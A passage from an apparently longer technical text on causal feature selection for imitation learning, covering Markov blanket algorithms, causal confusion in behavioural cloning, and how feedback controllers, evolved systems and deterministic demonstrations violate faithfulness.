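The wiring fault is independent of braking, but it belongs to the blanket because it is another parent of the brake light. If the light is on, a wiring fault makes it less likely that the driver is braking. The school and the car behind are correlated with braking but give no further information about it once the blanket is known.

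*Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning* (Pellet and Elisseeff, 2008) defines a variable as strongly relevant to a target if it carries information about the target that the other variables together lack. Under faithfulness, the strongly relevant variables are exactly the target's Markov blanket. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2018) therefore describes the blanket as the theoretically optimal set of inputs for classification.

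The original four variables show why the Markov blanket can be the wrong set of inputs for a policy. The blanket of braking consists of its two parents, the pedestrian and the red signal, and the brake light. A policy that sees only the parents can predict 95% of the driver's recorded actions. A policy that also sees the brake light can predict 98%, and it does best by copying the light and ignoring the parents. When a pedestrian is in the road but the brake light is unlit, the driver is braking in only 28% of cases.

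On the road, the policy has to act before the light can respond, so the light shows only what the car was doing a moment ago. A policy that copies the light changes its action only when the light is wrong, which happens 2% of the time. In the long run, the car brakes half the time, whether or not anyone is in the road. A policy that uses the parents brakes for every pedestrian and red signal. On held-out recordings, the policy that copies the light would score better than the one that uses the parents.

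The term "causal feature selection" can mislead here. In *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) describe its aim as finding features with a direct impact on the outcome, but define it as finding the Markov blanket. Their example graph labels five features as causal, but only two of them are causes of the outcome. An analyst who wants to exclude the brake light needs to select only the outcome's parents. The imitation backdoor criterion also excludes all effects of the action.

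### Finding the blanket without the whole graph

PC learns the graph of all the variables, but an analyst who is choosing inputs for a policy needs only the part around the action. Margaritis and Thrun, in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods*, find the blanket of a single variable with an algorithm called Grow-Shrink:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Grow: add any variable that depends on the target given the current set, and repeat until there are none left.
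3. Shrink: remove any variable that is independent of the target given the rest of the set, and repeat until there are none left.

Suppose the algorithm looks for the blanket of braking in the seven-variable graph and begins with the school. The school is correlated with braking, so the algorithm adds it to the set, followed by the pedestrian, the red signal and the brake light. The wiring fault is independent of braking at first but becomes dependent once the brake light is in the set, so the algorithm adds it too. It leaves out the car behind, which is independent of braking given the brake light. In the shrinking phase, it removes the school, which is independent of braking now that the set includes the pedestrian. The blanket is the remaining four variables: the pedestrian, the red signal, the brake light and the wiring fault.

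*Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos and Aliferis, 2003) introduced IAMB (Incremental Association Markov Blanket), which changes the order in which variables enter the set. Grow-Shrink ranks variables once, by their association with the target alone. This puts variables such as the wiring fault near the end, and by then the set may contain many false members that make the tests unreliable. IAMB recalculates the associations after each addition and adds the variable with the strongest association given the current set. The wiring fault can then enter soon after the light.

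With 1,000 variables, IAMB needs about 7,000 calculations to find a target's Markov blanket of six variables, if it adds no false members. PC needs 499,500 tests for its first round alone. Most versions of IAMB took less than 20 minutes on a simulated network of this size, using 2003 computers.

Both algorithms can miss causes that matter only in combination. Suppose a robot turns left when exactly one of two lamps is on, and each lamp is independently on half of the time. The turn is independent of each lamp alone, so the growing phase ends with an empty set. IAMB's proof of correctness requires composition (Boege, 2025, *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*), which means that if a variable is independent of each of two others, it is also independent of the pair. Faithfulness guarantees composition, but the lamp example violates both.

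IAMB also needs a lot of data, because it conditions on the whole current set. Yu and colleagues write that the number of records it requires grows exponentially with the size of the blanket. Later algorithms use smaller conditioning sets to look for the target's parents and effects first, and then look for the other parents of those effects.

Identifying which members of the blanket are parents takes further tests. Pellet and Elisseeff's algorithm first finds the blanket of every variable and joins each variable to the members of its blanket. This creates a false edge between the pedestrian and the red signal, whose only connection is their shared effect, braking. The algorithm then removes such edges and finds the colliders much as PC does, which identifies the pedestrian and the signal as parents of braking.

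### Edges at the action without an arrowhead

Sometimes the tests don't determine the direction of an edge connected to the action, as in pedestrian – braking – brake light, where braking is the action. Using both neighbours as inputs would include the brake light, which is an effect of braking, while using neither would leave the policy with no inputs.

The equivalence class reduces the number of possible sets of parents for braking. PC has ruled out a collider at braking, so the pedestrian and the light cannot both be parents, which leaves the pedestrian alone, the light alone, or neither. In the city where pedestrians step out on red, undirected edges join the pedestrian, the signal and the light to braking. Any two parents must share an edge, which leaves five possible sets out of eight: none, each variable alone, and the pedestrian with the signal.

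The analyst can then train a policy for each set and choose between them using information from outside the recording. De Haan and colleagues do this without independence tests, starting from all 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets of *n* inputs. They train a single network that can act as the policy for any subset. In each training step, the network receives a random subset of the inputs, with the others set to zero, and a list of which inputs are present.

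They choose the subset either by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Both are interventions, so this method needs more than the recorded data. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, object that its complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which would make it too computationally demanding for driving. However, the search itself doesn't try every subset. It fits one weight per input to the results so far and uses these weights to decide which subsets to try next.

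### What time order adds

If every input comes before the action, the action has no effects among the inputs and therefore shares none with them, so its Markov blanket consists only of its parents. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2019) make the same point about predicting hard disk failures from earlier measurements in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*.

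Earlier braking causes the brake light that the driving policy sees before it acts. If the driver responds only to what is in the road now, that light is outside the Markov blanket of the current action.

When the time order is known, the procedure that runs one test per pair of variables can be applied to the action alone, which gives a simple rule for choosing the policy's inputs. Each input is tested against the action given all the other current inputs, and is kept if the test finds a dependence.

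- Under faithfulness, no set separates a parent from the action, so the test finds a dependence, given enough data.
- If an input is not a parent, every path from it to the action has to pass through a parent just before the action. The arrow from this parent points to the action, so the parent is not a collider on the path. Conditioning on it blocks the path, even if conditioning on the other inputs has opened a collider elsewhere.

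The rule doesn't require knowing the order of the inputs. It also requires much less than full faithfulness. Each parent only has to make a difference to the action when the other inputs are held fixed, so the rule still works when paths cancel. It also works for the robot with two lamps, because each lamp determines the turn once the other is known.

Pellet and Elisseeff call this kind of test total conditioning. They use it without a time order, where it finds the target's Markov blanket instead of its parents. For jointly normal data, it amounts to regressing the target on all the other variables and running a t-test on each coefficient. They note that the regression is impossible with fewer records than variables, that the tests have little power in small samples, and that correlated predictors make the individual coefficients hard to determine. A variant that repeatedly drops the least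 significant predictors and refits the regression finds more true links, but they expect it to add more false ones.

When there are many inputs, testing each one conditional on all the others may not work outside linear models. Yang and colleagues instead start with small conditioning sets, as the PC algorithm does. This gives each test more power, but near-cancellations can again cause errors.

Samsami and colleagues applied time-ordered tests to driving. A camera image has too many pixels to test one by one, and a single pixel has no fixed meaning, so they trained a network to compress a bird's-eye view of the traffic into 128 numbers, each meant to capture a separate feature of the scene. They then tested whether the history of each number helped to predict the expert's next speed, and kept only two of the 128. Because the tests keep or drop whole numbers, they cannot separate a cause,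 such as the pedestrian, from a nuisance variable, such as the brake light, if the compression mixed both into one number.

Samsami and colleagues assume causal sufficiency, and the rule fails without it. In the earlier example with the missed pedestrian, the rule keeps the other car's braking, which is evidence of the pedestrian. It also keeps the obstacle ahead of the other car, although it is independent of the driver's braking. If the other car brakes with no obstacle ahead of it, a pedestrian is more likely, so the obstacle becomes informative once the other car's braking is known. FCI excludes both variables in this case.

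An incomplete history causes the same problem. If a driver tends to keep braking, the previous action is a cause of the present one. If the previous action is missing from the inputs, the brake light passes the test because it indicates whether the driver was already braking. The rule can also fail if someone has filtered the runs by outcome, or if each record covers a whole second, since the light may then respond to braking in the same record.

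### When cause and nuisance variable almost always coincide

Selecting inputs may not help, even if all the assumptions hold. Let *c* be the causes of the expert's action *a*, and *s* the nuisance variables. Then P(*a* | *c*, *s*) = P(*a* | *c*) for every combination of *c* and *s* that occurs. A flexible policy trained on unlimited data that cover all combinations learns these probabilities, so it ignores *s* without needing a causal graph.

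Selection can therefore matter only if some combinations are rare or missing. If the brake light were on exactly when a pedestrian was in the road, each would be independent of braking given the other, and the rule would discard both. Margaritis and Thrun note that a variable can have more than one minimal blanket if two of the other variables are equal.

Exact equality is not necessary. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example with three continuous variables. *A* lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. *B* is *A* plus noise of at most 0.3. *X* is close to 10 if *B* is positive and close to 0 if *B* is negative. Given *B*, *A* adds no information about *X*. *A* and *B* always have the same sign, so given *A*, *B* adds no information about *X* either. The data fit both *A* → *B* → *X* and *B* ← *A* → *X*, and Peters knows of no method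 that could find the right graph from them.

The property that fails here is called intersection. It means that if *X* is independent of *A* given *B*, and of *B* given *A*, then *X* is independent of the pair. Boege describes a condition that guarantees intersection for variables with finitely many values. It uses a graph whose nodes are the values of *A* and the values of *B*, with an edge between any two that can occur together. If this graph is connected, intersection holds for every possible *X*.

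For the pedestrian and the light, this condition is easy to meet. If the two always coincide, the lines join their values into two separate pairs. A single exception, such as a pedestrian with the light off, connects the pairs. In principle, the tests can then find the cause however rare the exception is, but a rarer exception requires more records.

A linear example shows how many. Suppose *a* is the pressure on the brake pedal, *c* is the closeness of the car ahead, and *s* is a nuisance variable that has a correlation of ρ with *c*. All three are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The driver follows *a* = 0.5*c* + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75. The analyst has 1,000 independent records and clones the driver by least squares, with both *c* and *s* as inputs. The standard error of each of the two weights is then about

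√(0.75 / (1,000 · (1 − ρ²))).

The test of *c* given *s* divides the estimated weight of *c* by this same standard error, so the test has less power when the clone's weights are more uncertain.

| Correlation of *c* and *s* | Standard error of each weight | Clone's mean squared error if *c* and *s* become unrelated | Power of the test for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.76 | nearly 100% |
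| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 73% |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 13% |
| 0.9999 | 1.94 | 8.25 | 6% |

On data like the recordings, the clone's mean squared error is about 0.75 in every row, so validation would not reveal the problem. For comparison, a policy that uses only *c* still has an error of about 0.75 when *c* and *s* become unrelated, and one that ignores both has an error of 1.

At a correlation of 0.9, the clone has little need for input selection. At 0.999 the need is great, but the rule selects *c* alone in only about 10% of recordings and discards both variables in about 85%. At 0.99, the rule selects correctly in about 71% of recordings, but its mistakes cancel the benefit, so the average error when *c* and *s* become unrelated is about 0.83 with or without selection. To reach 80% power, the test needs about 1,200 records at a correlation of 0.99, 12,000 at 0.999 and 118,000 at 0.9999.

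IAMB would rarely discard both *c* and the nuisance variable, because it starts with the better predictor. It would start with *c* in about 90% of recordings at a correlation of 0.99, but in only 66% at 0.999. In most of the remaining recordings, it would keep only the nuisance variable.

This example doesn't rule out a benefit for neural networks. Least squares gives every record the proper weight, whereas a network may learn to rely on the brake light despite the few frames that contradict it. A test that counts those frames could then detect evidence that training missed. But the test can use only the information in those frames, which were also in the network's training data.

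### Feedback or causal confusion

Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures of cloned policies to feedback rather than causal confusion. They measure the resulting shift in the data by *C*, the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the policy encounters a situation to how often the expert does.

Suppose the driver from the beginning, who brakes in 10% of frames, brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. Then 1% of the recorded frames have a pedestrian in the road and the light off. A policy that copies the light never brakes, so the light stays off and this combination appears in 10% of the frames when the policy drives. *C* is therefore 10.

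Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy with an error rate of ε on the recordings makes at most about *TC*ε errors in *T* steps. The policy that copies the light has an error rate of 2%, so with *C* = 10 the limit over 1,000 frames is 200 errors. It makes about 100, one for each frame with a pedestrian.

Their remedy, which uses no causal graph or independence tests, is to run the policy in a simulator, estimate the ratio for each situation, and weight the recorded frames by that ratio. Frames with a pedestrian and no light then count ten times, and the training error of the policy that copies the light rises from 2% to 10%. A policy that responds to the pedestrian still has an error of zero, so training now favours it.

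Spencer and colleagues also question the evidence for causal confusion. On common control benchmarks, they found that plain behavioural cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly always performed within the expert's margin of error. They also repeated experiments by de Haan and colleagues, using stronger optimisation and different types of model, and report that cloning gave reasonable results.

De Haan and colleagues accept that the data distribution shifts, but argue that causality explains why this does harm, because the shift changes how the expert's action relates to nuisance variables but not how it relates to its true causes. In their experiments, policies given the previous action as an input either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. The need for more demonstrations fits the view of Spencer and colleagues that the problem is a shortage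 of data. The cases where the policies never matched are harder to interpret, since the number of demonstrations was limited.

The two accounts mostly describe the same failure, and Tagor and colleagues list causal confusion and feedback-driven shift as variations of one problem. The accounts differ if the previous action causes the present one. Spencer and colleagues note that a controller often has to account for its past actions to act smoothly. A correct causal graph then includes the previous action among the present action's parents, and a policy that gives it slightly too much weight can still get stuck braking. Choosing the parents as inputs does not prevent this, but weighting the frames might.

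The weighting proposed by Spencer and colleagues works only if the recording includes the situations that matter. If no frame shows a pedestrian while the light is off, there is no frame to give more weight to, and no independence test can tell the pedestrian from the light. In that case, Spencer and colleagues consider further access to the expert unavoidable unless the network can represent the right policy and training happens to find it.

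## Controlled systems in which causes and effects look unrelated

The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellations have probability zero, is weakest for controlled systems. A thermostat, a cruise control or a careful driver keeps some quantity steady, so things that would otherwise change it seem to have no effect.

### Why exact cancellation seems unlikely

*When Dependence Disappears*, an undated manuscript on faithfulness, uses a well-known example from Hesslow (1976). Contraceptive pills increase the risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, but they also prevent pregnancy, which increases the same risk.

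Suppose 20% of women who don't take the pill are pregnant and none of those who take it are. Thrombosis affects 2 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, 4 in 10,000 who are on the pill and 12 in 10,000 who are pregnant. The overall risk without the pill is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 in 10,000, the same as with it. The pill and thrombosis are therefore independent, even though the pill doubles the risk for women who are not pregnant. PC deletes the edge between them and draws pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, which makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy.

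Slightly different numbers would break this cancellation. If 21% of the women without the pill were pregnant, their risk would be 4.1 in 10,000, and a large enough sample would reveal the difference. In a linear model, a direct effect of strength *a* cancels an indirect effect of strength *bc* only if *a* = −*bc*. The points (*a*, *b*, *c*) that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017) compares exact cancellation to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board and hitting one particular line.

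Spirtes and colleagues proved the general result for linear models with normal noise, and *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek 2013, first published in 1995) proved it for variables with finitely many values. Any independence that the graph does not imply requires the parameters to solve a polynomial equation whose solutions have zero volume. A graph has only finitely many such equations, so if the parameters come from any smooth distribution, the data are faithful with probability one.

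In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) extend the result to many other families of distributions. They also prove, without assuming a particular family, that every unfaithful model has faithful models arbitrarily close to it and that a faithful model stays faithful under any small enough change.

Meek noted that near violations of faithfulness, which strong faithfulness rules out by assumption, are the important cases when learning from real data. The defence of faithfulness also assumes that nothing pushes the parameters towards values at which effects cancel. Boeken and colleagues themselves give a realistic counterexample, in which opening a window signals a thermostat to turn up the heating and the extra heat exactly offsets the cold air.

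### A thermostat that hides its own effect

Let *D* be an outdoor disturbance, such as a change in the weather, and *C* the heating's response to it. The indoor temperature *T*, measured from its usual level, follows

*T* = *D* + *C* + *e*, with *C* = −*kD*,

where *e* is noise, for instance from people opening doors. *D* has variance 1 and *e* has variance 0.25. The number *k* is the share of the disturbance that the heating offsets. Substituting *C* gives *T* = (1 − *k*)*D* + *e*. At *k* = 1, the temperature consists only of noise and is independent of both the weather and the heating, although both cause it.

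An engineer wants *k* to be as close to 1 as possible. The table shows what happens as *k* approaches 1. The last column gives the approximate number of independent records that Fisher's z needs to detect the dependence between *D* and *T* with 80% power at the 5% level.

| *k* | Standard deviation of *T* | Correlation of *D* and *T* | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 13 |
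| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 790 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 19,600 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

At *k* = 0.95, a test on 200 records usually misses the dependence, so the probability-zero argument doesn't help here. If engineers build thermostats with *k* spread smoothly between 0.95 and 1.05, the probability that any of them has *k* exactly 1 is zero, but with 200 records PC will still usually delete the edge between weather and temperature.

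The correlation between heating and temperature has the same size but the opposite sign. When *k* is below 1, the house is slightly colder on days with more heating, so an analyst who interpreted the correlation as causal would conclude that heating cools the house.

A little independent variation in the heating can reveal the effects. Suppose *k* is 1 and the heating also varies for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 0.04. The weather and the temperature are still uncorrelated, so PC deletes their edge in its first round. But their partial correlation given the heating is about 0.37, as is the partial correlation between the heating and the temperature given the weather. An analyst who knows the time order and runs only these two tests would need fewer than 100 records to detect both effects. Without the extra variation, the weather completely determines the heating, which violates faithfulness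 at every value of *k* and makes both tests impossible.

### Controllers that sense only the result

The thermostat in this model responds to the weather, whereas an ordinary one responds to the room. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated controllers of the ordinary kind. In the notation of the thermostat, his simplest one follows

d*C*/d*t* = 100(*R* − *T*), with *T* = *C* + *D*,

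where *R* is the temperature setting. The heating keeps increasing while the room is colder than the setting and keeps decreasing while it is warmer. In the simulation, *R* was constant and *D* varied randomly over about a second, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
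| Disturbance and temperature | yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and heating | no | −0.999 |

The correlation between heating and temperature would be zero for any gain, not only for 100. With a constant setting, the room's deviation from it is proportional to the rate of change of the heating. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. If a quantity *x* has mean zero, the integral of *x* · d*x*/d*t* is half the change in *x*², which stays bounded, so the average of *x* · d*x*/d*t* shrinks to zero as the period grows. This violation of faithfulness therefore needs no special parameter values, and the probability-zero defence does not apply.

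The correlation between disturbance and temperature is small but not zero. Because *T* = *C* + *D*, and *T* and *C* are uncorrelated, the correlation between *T* and *D* equals the standard deviation of *T* divided by that of *D*. In the simulation, the standard deviation of *D* was 23.2 times that of *T*, so the correlation was 1/23.2, or 0.043. A better controller would make it smaller.

Kennaway treats 0.043 as indistinguishable from zero. The simulation had a million time steps, but successive steps were almost identical, and the correlation between two unrelated signals had a standard deviation of 0.023. A run ten times as long would probably distinguish 0.043 from zero, but PC's output would be no better. PC would find that heating and temperature are independent, that both depend on the disturbance, and that they become dependent given the disturbance. It would then draw

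heating → weather ← temperature.

This graph agrees with every test. More generally, Kennaway points out that the data from his controllers are faithful to some causal graph but never to the true one, so checking for violations of faithfulness cannot detect the error.

Tests for nonlinear dependence help only if the records are close enough together in time. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. The two are uncorrelated, but if the voltage is a sine wave, plotting one against the other gives an ellipse, which such a test would detect. If the voltage varies irregularly and the analyst samples it too slowly, the plot is a shapeless cloud and all measures of dependence approach zero.

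Incomplete records make the causal relationship even harder to detect. With the whole disturbance recorded, *C* + *D* matches the temperature exactly. When Kennaway left 10% of the disturbance's variance unrecorded, the correlation between *C* + *D* and the temperature fell from 1 to 0.13, because the temperature varies much less than the missing part of the disturbance.

Kennaway concludes that control systems "actively destroy the data that current techniques of causal analysis work from". Experiments can still reveal control systems. If an experimenter disturbs a quantity in a way that ought to change it and it barely changes, something else must have changed to oppose the disturbance, probably the controller's output. But the results can mislead someone who doesn't suspect a controller. For example, a candle next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room because the furnace produces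 less heat, and an observer might look for a sensor that detects candles.

### Evolved systems

Natural selection can also favour parameters that cancel. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that the probability-zero defence assumes that nature draws parameters at random. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people encounter them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random.

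Her main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness changes with the tides and seasons. The slugs can seal off their mantle, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. The saltiness outside affects the saltiness inside in several ways, but the two are independent over the range of conditions in which the slugs live. Slugs with badly matched mechanisms would have died, so the survivors' parameters cluster around the balanced values. The balance also holds across that range, so changing the outside saltiness slightly would not reveal the connection.

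One objection is that the balance in real organisms is only approximate, so faithfulness is not strictly violated and the right experiment would expose the mismatch. Andersen replies that choosing this experiment requires knowing which variables to change and by how much, which means already knowing much of the causal graph. A researcher who is still looking for the graph can't distinguish an approximate balance from an exact one. Slow measurements can also make causes and effects look unrelated. If a process returns to equilibrium within 50 milliseconds, a device that records it every 500 milliseconds will miss the response.

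Weinberger replies that if two parameters match for a reason, either something influenced both or the cases were selected for matching. In the evolutionary case, survival depends on both parameters, so it is a collider, and a biologist who studies only living animals has conditioned on it. If the population also included the animals that died, the effects would not cancel on average, and faithfulness would hold.

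The same paper discusses a city that improves its roads, which makes people drive faster, and hires just enough police to keep the number of deaths unchanged. The missing variable is the city's decision, which depends on how dangerous the roads are. If the data include cities that made other decisions, road improvements and deaths are dependent again.

This reply shows that faithfulness can hold in a larger model, but that is of little use to someone with a fixed dataset. A biologist cannot add the slugs that died to the table, and a log from one thermostat contains no data on unheated houses. PC will make the same mistake on these data whether the cause is a violation of faithfulness or the selection of cases.

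*When Dependence Disappears* argues that effects can also be hidden without matched parameters. Predators may reduce the growth of their prey in one phase of an ecological cycle and increase it in another, so that predators and prey growth seem nearly unrelated over the whole cycle. However, the effects in the two phases must still roughly cancel. If they are equally strong and one phase lasts 55% of the time, the average effect is a tenth as large as the effect in either phase. A large sample could detect this, and recording the phase would remove the problem.

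### Short and long time scales

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees with the critics that the probability-zero defence fails for homeostasis, the process by which a system keeps a quantity near a stable level. Such systems are common, so violations of faithfulness are common too. But Weinberger denies that these violations resemble the pill example or undermine causal inference.

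Its main example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. Two balls spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. A brief change in the engine's load changes its speed, which changes the valve, which changes the speed again, and so on. A causal path therefore leads from the change in load to the engine's speed 100 time steps later, but by then the engine has recovered and the two are independent. The influence dies out along a single chain, without a second path cancelling it, as it does when a nudged pendulum comes to rest.

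The philosopher Boone argued that homeostasis violates the assumption that causal graphs have no cycles, rather than faithfulness. Giving each variable a separate node at each time step removes the cycle, but the independence remains.

Weinberger proposes using different graphs for different time scales. Over short periods, the load affects the engine's speed, and the effect appears in data from such periods. Over long periods, a brief change in load makes no difference to the speed, so a graph without an arrow from load to speed is correct. In the same sense, turning on an oven does not affect the long-run temperature of a room with a thermostat. A violation arises only if someone applies the short-term graph to a period long enough for the system to recover.

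This works if the analyst knows how quickly the system recovers and can take measurements faster than that. It does not fully answer Kennaway, whose violation involves heating and temperature measured at the same moment. In other simulations, Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller's response, and heating and temperature were still uncorrelated.

In a later paper, *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), Weinberger argues that the governor does not hold the engine's speed constant. A heavier load needs more steam, and the valve opens further only if the engine runs more slowly. This is proportional control: the response is proportional to the current error, so some error must remain. Integral control adds up past errors and can return the system exactly to its setting. Kennaway's simplest controller and a car's cruise control both use integral control.

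Proportional control can produce the values in the thermostat table. Suppose a controller with gain *g* sets the heating to −*g* times the room's true deviation from its setting, and *e* is the error of the analyst's thermometer. The heating then offsets a share *k* = *g*/(1 + *g*) of the disturbance, so a gain of 19 gives *k* = 0.95 and a gain of 99 gives 0.99. No finite gain reaches 1, but the dependence soon becomes too weak to detect as the gain rises.

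Weinberger also argues that a long-term graph is valid as long as nobody intervenes on the variables in a feedback loop. In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the water level settles where outflow equals inflow. Widening the drain lowers the water level but does not change the long-run outflow. If someone holds the water level fixed by adding water from another source, the outflow no longer equals the inflow from the tap, because this removes the feedback that kept them equal.

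This condition is hard to meet when the purpose is to train a policy. A policy that replaces the thermostat removes the feedback loop, so a graph that was correct for the old system may no longer be correct.

### Choosing inputs for actions and for predictions

How this affects the choice of inputs depends on whether the analyst wants to copy the controller or predict the results of its actions. The analysis below is inferred from the models above, not from experiments.

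In the thermostat model where the heating responds to the weather, heating and weather are perfectly correlated at every *k* above zero. An independence test will find the cause of the action even when control is perfect, so the faithfulness violation does no harm to an analyst choosing inputs for a cloned policy.

The effects of the weather and the heating on the temperature don't appear in the recorded data, so an analyst choosing inputs for a model of the temperature would discard both. On the recorded data, this model would predict as well as any other. But it would predict that switching off the heating makes no difference, when the standard deviation of the temperature would rise from 0.50 to 1.12.

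A controller that senses only the result it controls is also harder to copy. In Kennaway's simulation, the heating responds to the temperature, not the disturbance, but its correlation is 0.002 with the temperature and −0.999 with the disturbance. Someone using pairwise tests to select the policy's inputs would therefore keep the disturbance and discard the temperature. Likewise, a driver who watches the speedometer and holds a steady speed over hills will seem to respond to the slope of the road.

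A policy with the wrong input would match the recorded actions closely but perform badly. Kennaway points out that a controller that works by sensing disturbances can't oppose the ones it doesn't sense. In the simulation with 10% of the disturbance's variance unrecorded, a policy that exactly offset the recorded part would leave the temperature with a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.046 under the original controller.

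An analyst can find the right input by comparing the temperature with the change in the heating at each time step instead of with the heating's level. In Kennaway's simplest system, this correlation is almost exactly −1. But it would weaken to about −0.4 if the analyst's thermometer had an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it would vanish if the records were a second apart.

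## Demonstrations in which the past fixes the present state

The tests can also miss a true cause when no effects cancel. If one variable is an exact function of others, it adds no information to them, so a test that conditions on those others finds it independent of everything else. De Haan and colleagues ruled out the PC algorithm for this reason. They argue in an appendix that the past often fixes what an expert sees next, and that a test that conditions on the past then finds no causes.

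The causal graph covers two time steps. The past, *Z*, consists of the previous observation and action. It influences every variable *X<sub>i</sub>* in the present observation, and some of these variables influence the expert's action *A*. The graph has no arrows between the present variables and none from *Z* directly to *A*. Conditioning on *Z* therefore blocks every path between *A* and a nuisance variable, meaning an *X<sub>i</sub>* that does not influence *A*. Under faithfulness, *X<sub>i</sub>* causes *A* exactly when the two are still dependent given *Z*.

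Now suppose that *X<sub>i</sub>* = *f*(*Z*). Once we know that *Z* = *z*, *X<sub>i</sub>* can only have the value *f*(*z*). For this value, P(*x* | *z*) = 1, so

P(*x*, *a* | *z*) = P(*a* | *z*) = P(*x* | *z*) · P(*a* | *z*).

For any other value of *X<sub>i</sub>*, both sides are zero. *X<sub>i</sub>* and *A* are therefore independent given *Z*. The proof doesn't depend on how the expert chooses the action, so it holds even if *X<sub>i</sub>* is the only thing the expert looks at.

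The driver in the opening example does not have this problem, because nothing in one frame determines whether a pedestrian steps out in the next. With the earlier numbers, and a driver who brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road, the pedestrian carries 0.469 bits of information about the braking, of which 0.126 bits remain given the previous frame. The brake light carries 0.343 bits, none of which remain. The test given the past is therefore right about both the pedestrian and the brake light.

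### The MountainCar test

In MountainCar, a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to gain speed. De Haan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an expert that pushes the car left, pushes it right or does nothing at each step. They added the previous action to the observed position and velocity as a nuisance variable, then estimated how much information each variable carries about the expert's action.

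| Variable | Information about the action (bits) | The same, given the past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Given the past, all three values are close to zero, so the test would classify the two causes as nuisance variables as well.

The last row shows how accurate the estimates are. The previous action is part of *Z*, so it is constant given *Z*, and the true value in the right-hand column is zero. The estimate of 0.027 bits is therefore all error. It is larger than the estimates for both causes, so this experiment could not have detected a real dependence of 0.01 or 0.02 bits. The proof is stronger evidence, and it applies because the simulator calculates the new position and velocity from the old ones and the action without noise.

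The past probably fixes the action too. The expert is a deep Q-network, which rates each possible action and takes the highest-rated one unless someone adds random exploration. Without exploration, the past determines the position and velocity, which determine the action, so the test compares two constants given the past.

### Constant goals and fixed scenery

De Haan and colleagues mention two more cases, a constant goal and the frame of the car around the windscreen. If someone tells a robot to fetch the red cup, every observation in that run contains the same goal, so the present goal adds no information given the past, even though every movement depends on it.

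Boeken and colleagues list deterministic relations and deterministic variables as separate sources of unfaithfulness. The goal stays the same within a run but can differ between runs, so an analyst can find its effect by comparing what the expert does in similar situations with different goals. The car frame looks the same in the whole dataset. A variable that never changes is independent of everything in every test, so the dataset contains no evidence of whether the driver responds to the frame.

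Such a variable does not harm a policy until it changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained two simulated robot arms to pass a cube from one to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay nearby. The policy's performance dropped sharply when they removed the irrelevant cubes.

### How PC loses a true edge

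Determinism can also mislead PC in data that have nothing to do with time steps. Suppose a timer sets the colour of a traffic signal, and a driver usually brakes when the signal is red:

timer → signal → braking.

All three pairs are dependent, so PC's first round removes nothing. In the second round, PC tests signal and braking given the timer. The timer fixes the signal's colour, so the two are independent given the timer, and PC deletes a true edge. PC also tests timer and braking given the signal. These are independent because the driver sees only the colour, so PC correctly deletes that edge. Braking then has no edges, whichever pair PC tests first. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, give the general form of this example, in which *Y* is a function of *X* in the chain *X* → *Y* → *Z*.

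This error leaves a visible contradiction, unlike the cancellation in the pill and thrombosis example. PC's graph implies that braking is independent of the timer and the signal, but the first round of tests found it dependent on both. Two of the six test results contradict the graph, so the coherency score of Faltenbacher and colleagues would be 0.67.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, found the same pattern in US census data on 3,000 people. The five variables were age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income, which is annual income multiplied by a constant. PC joined the two incomes to each other but to none of the other variables.

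### Conditioning on the present instead of the past

De Haan and colleagues prove that determinism rules out tests that condition on the past. An analyst who knows the time order can still test each input given the other present inputs, so the proof does not support their more general conclusion that determinism makes passive causal discovery "inapplicable" and that finding the causes requires interventions.

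In MountainCar, this rule requires three tests.

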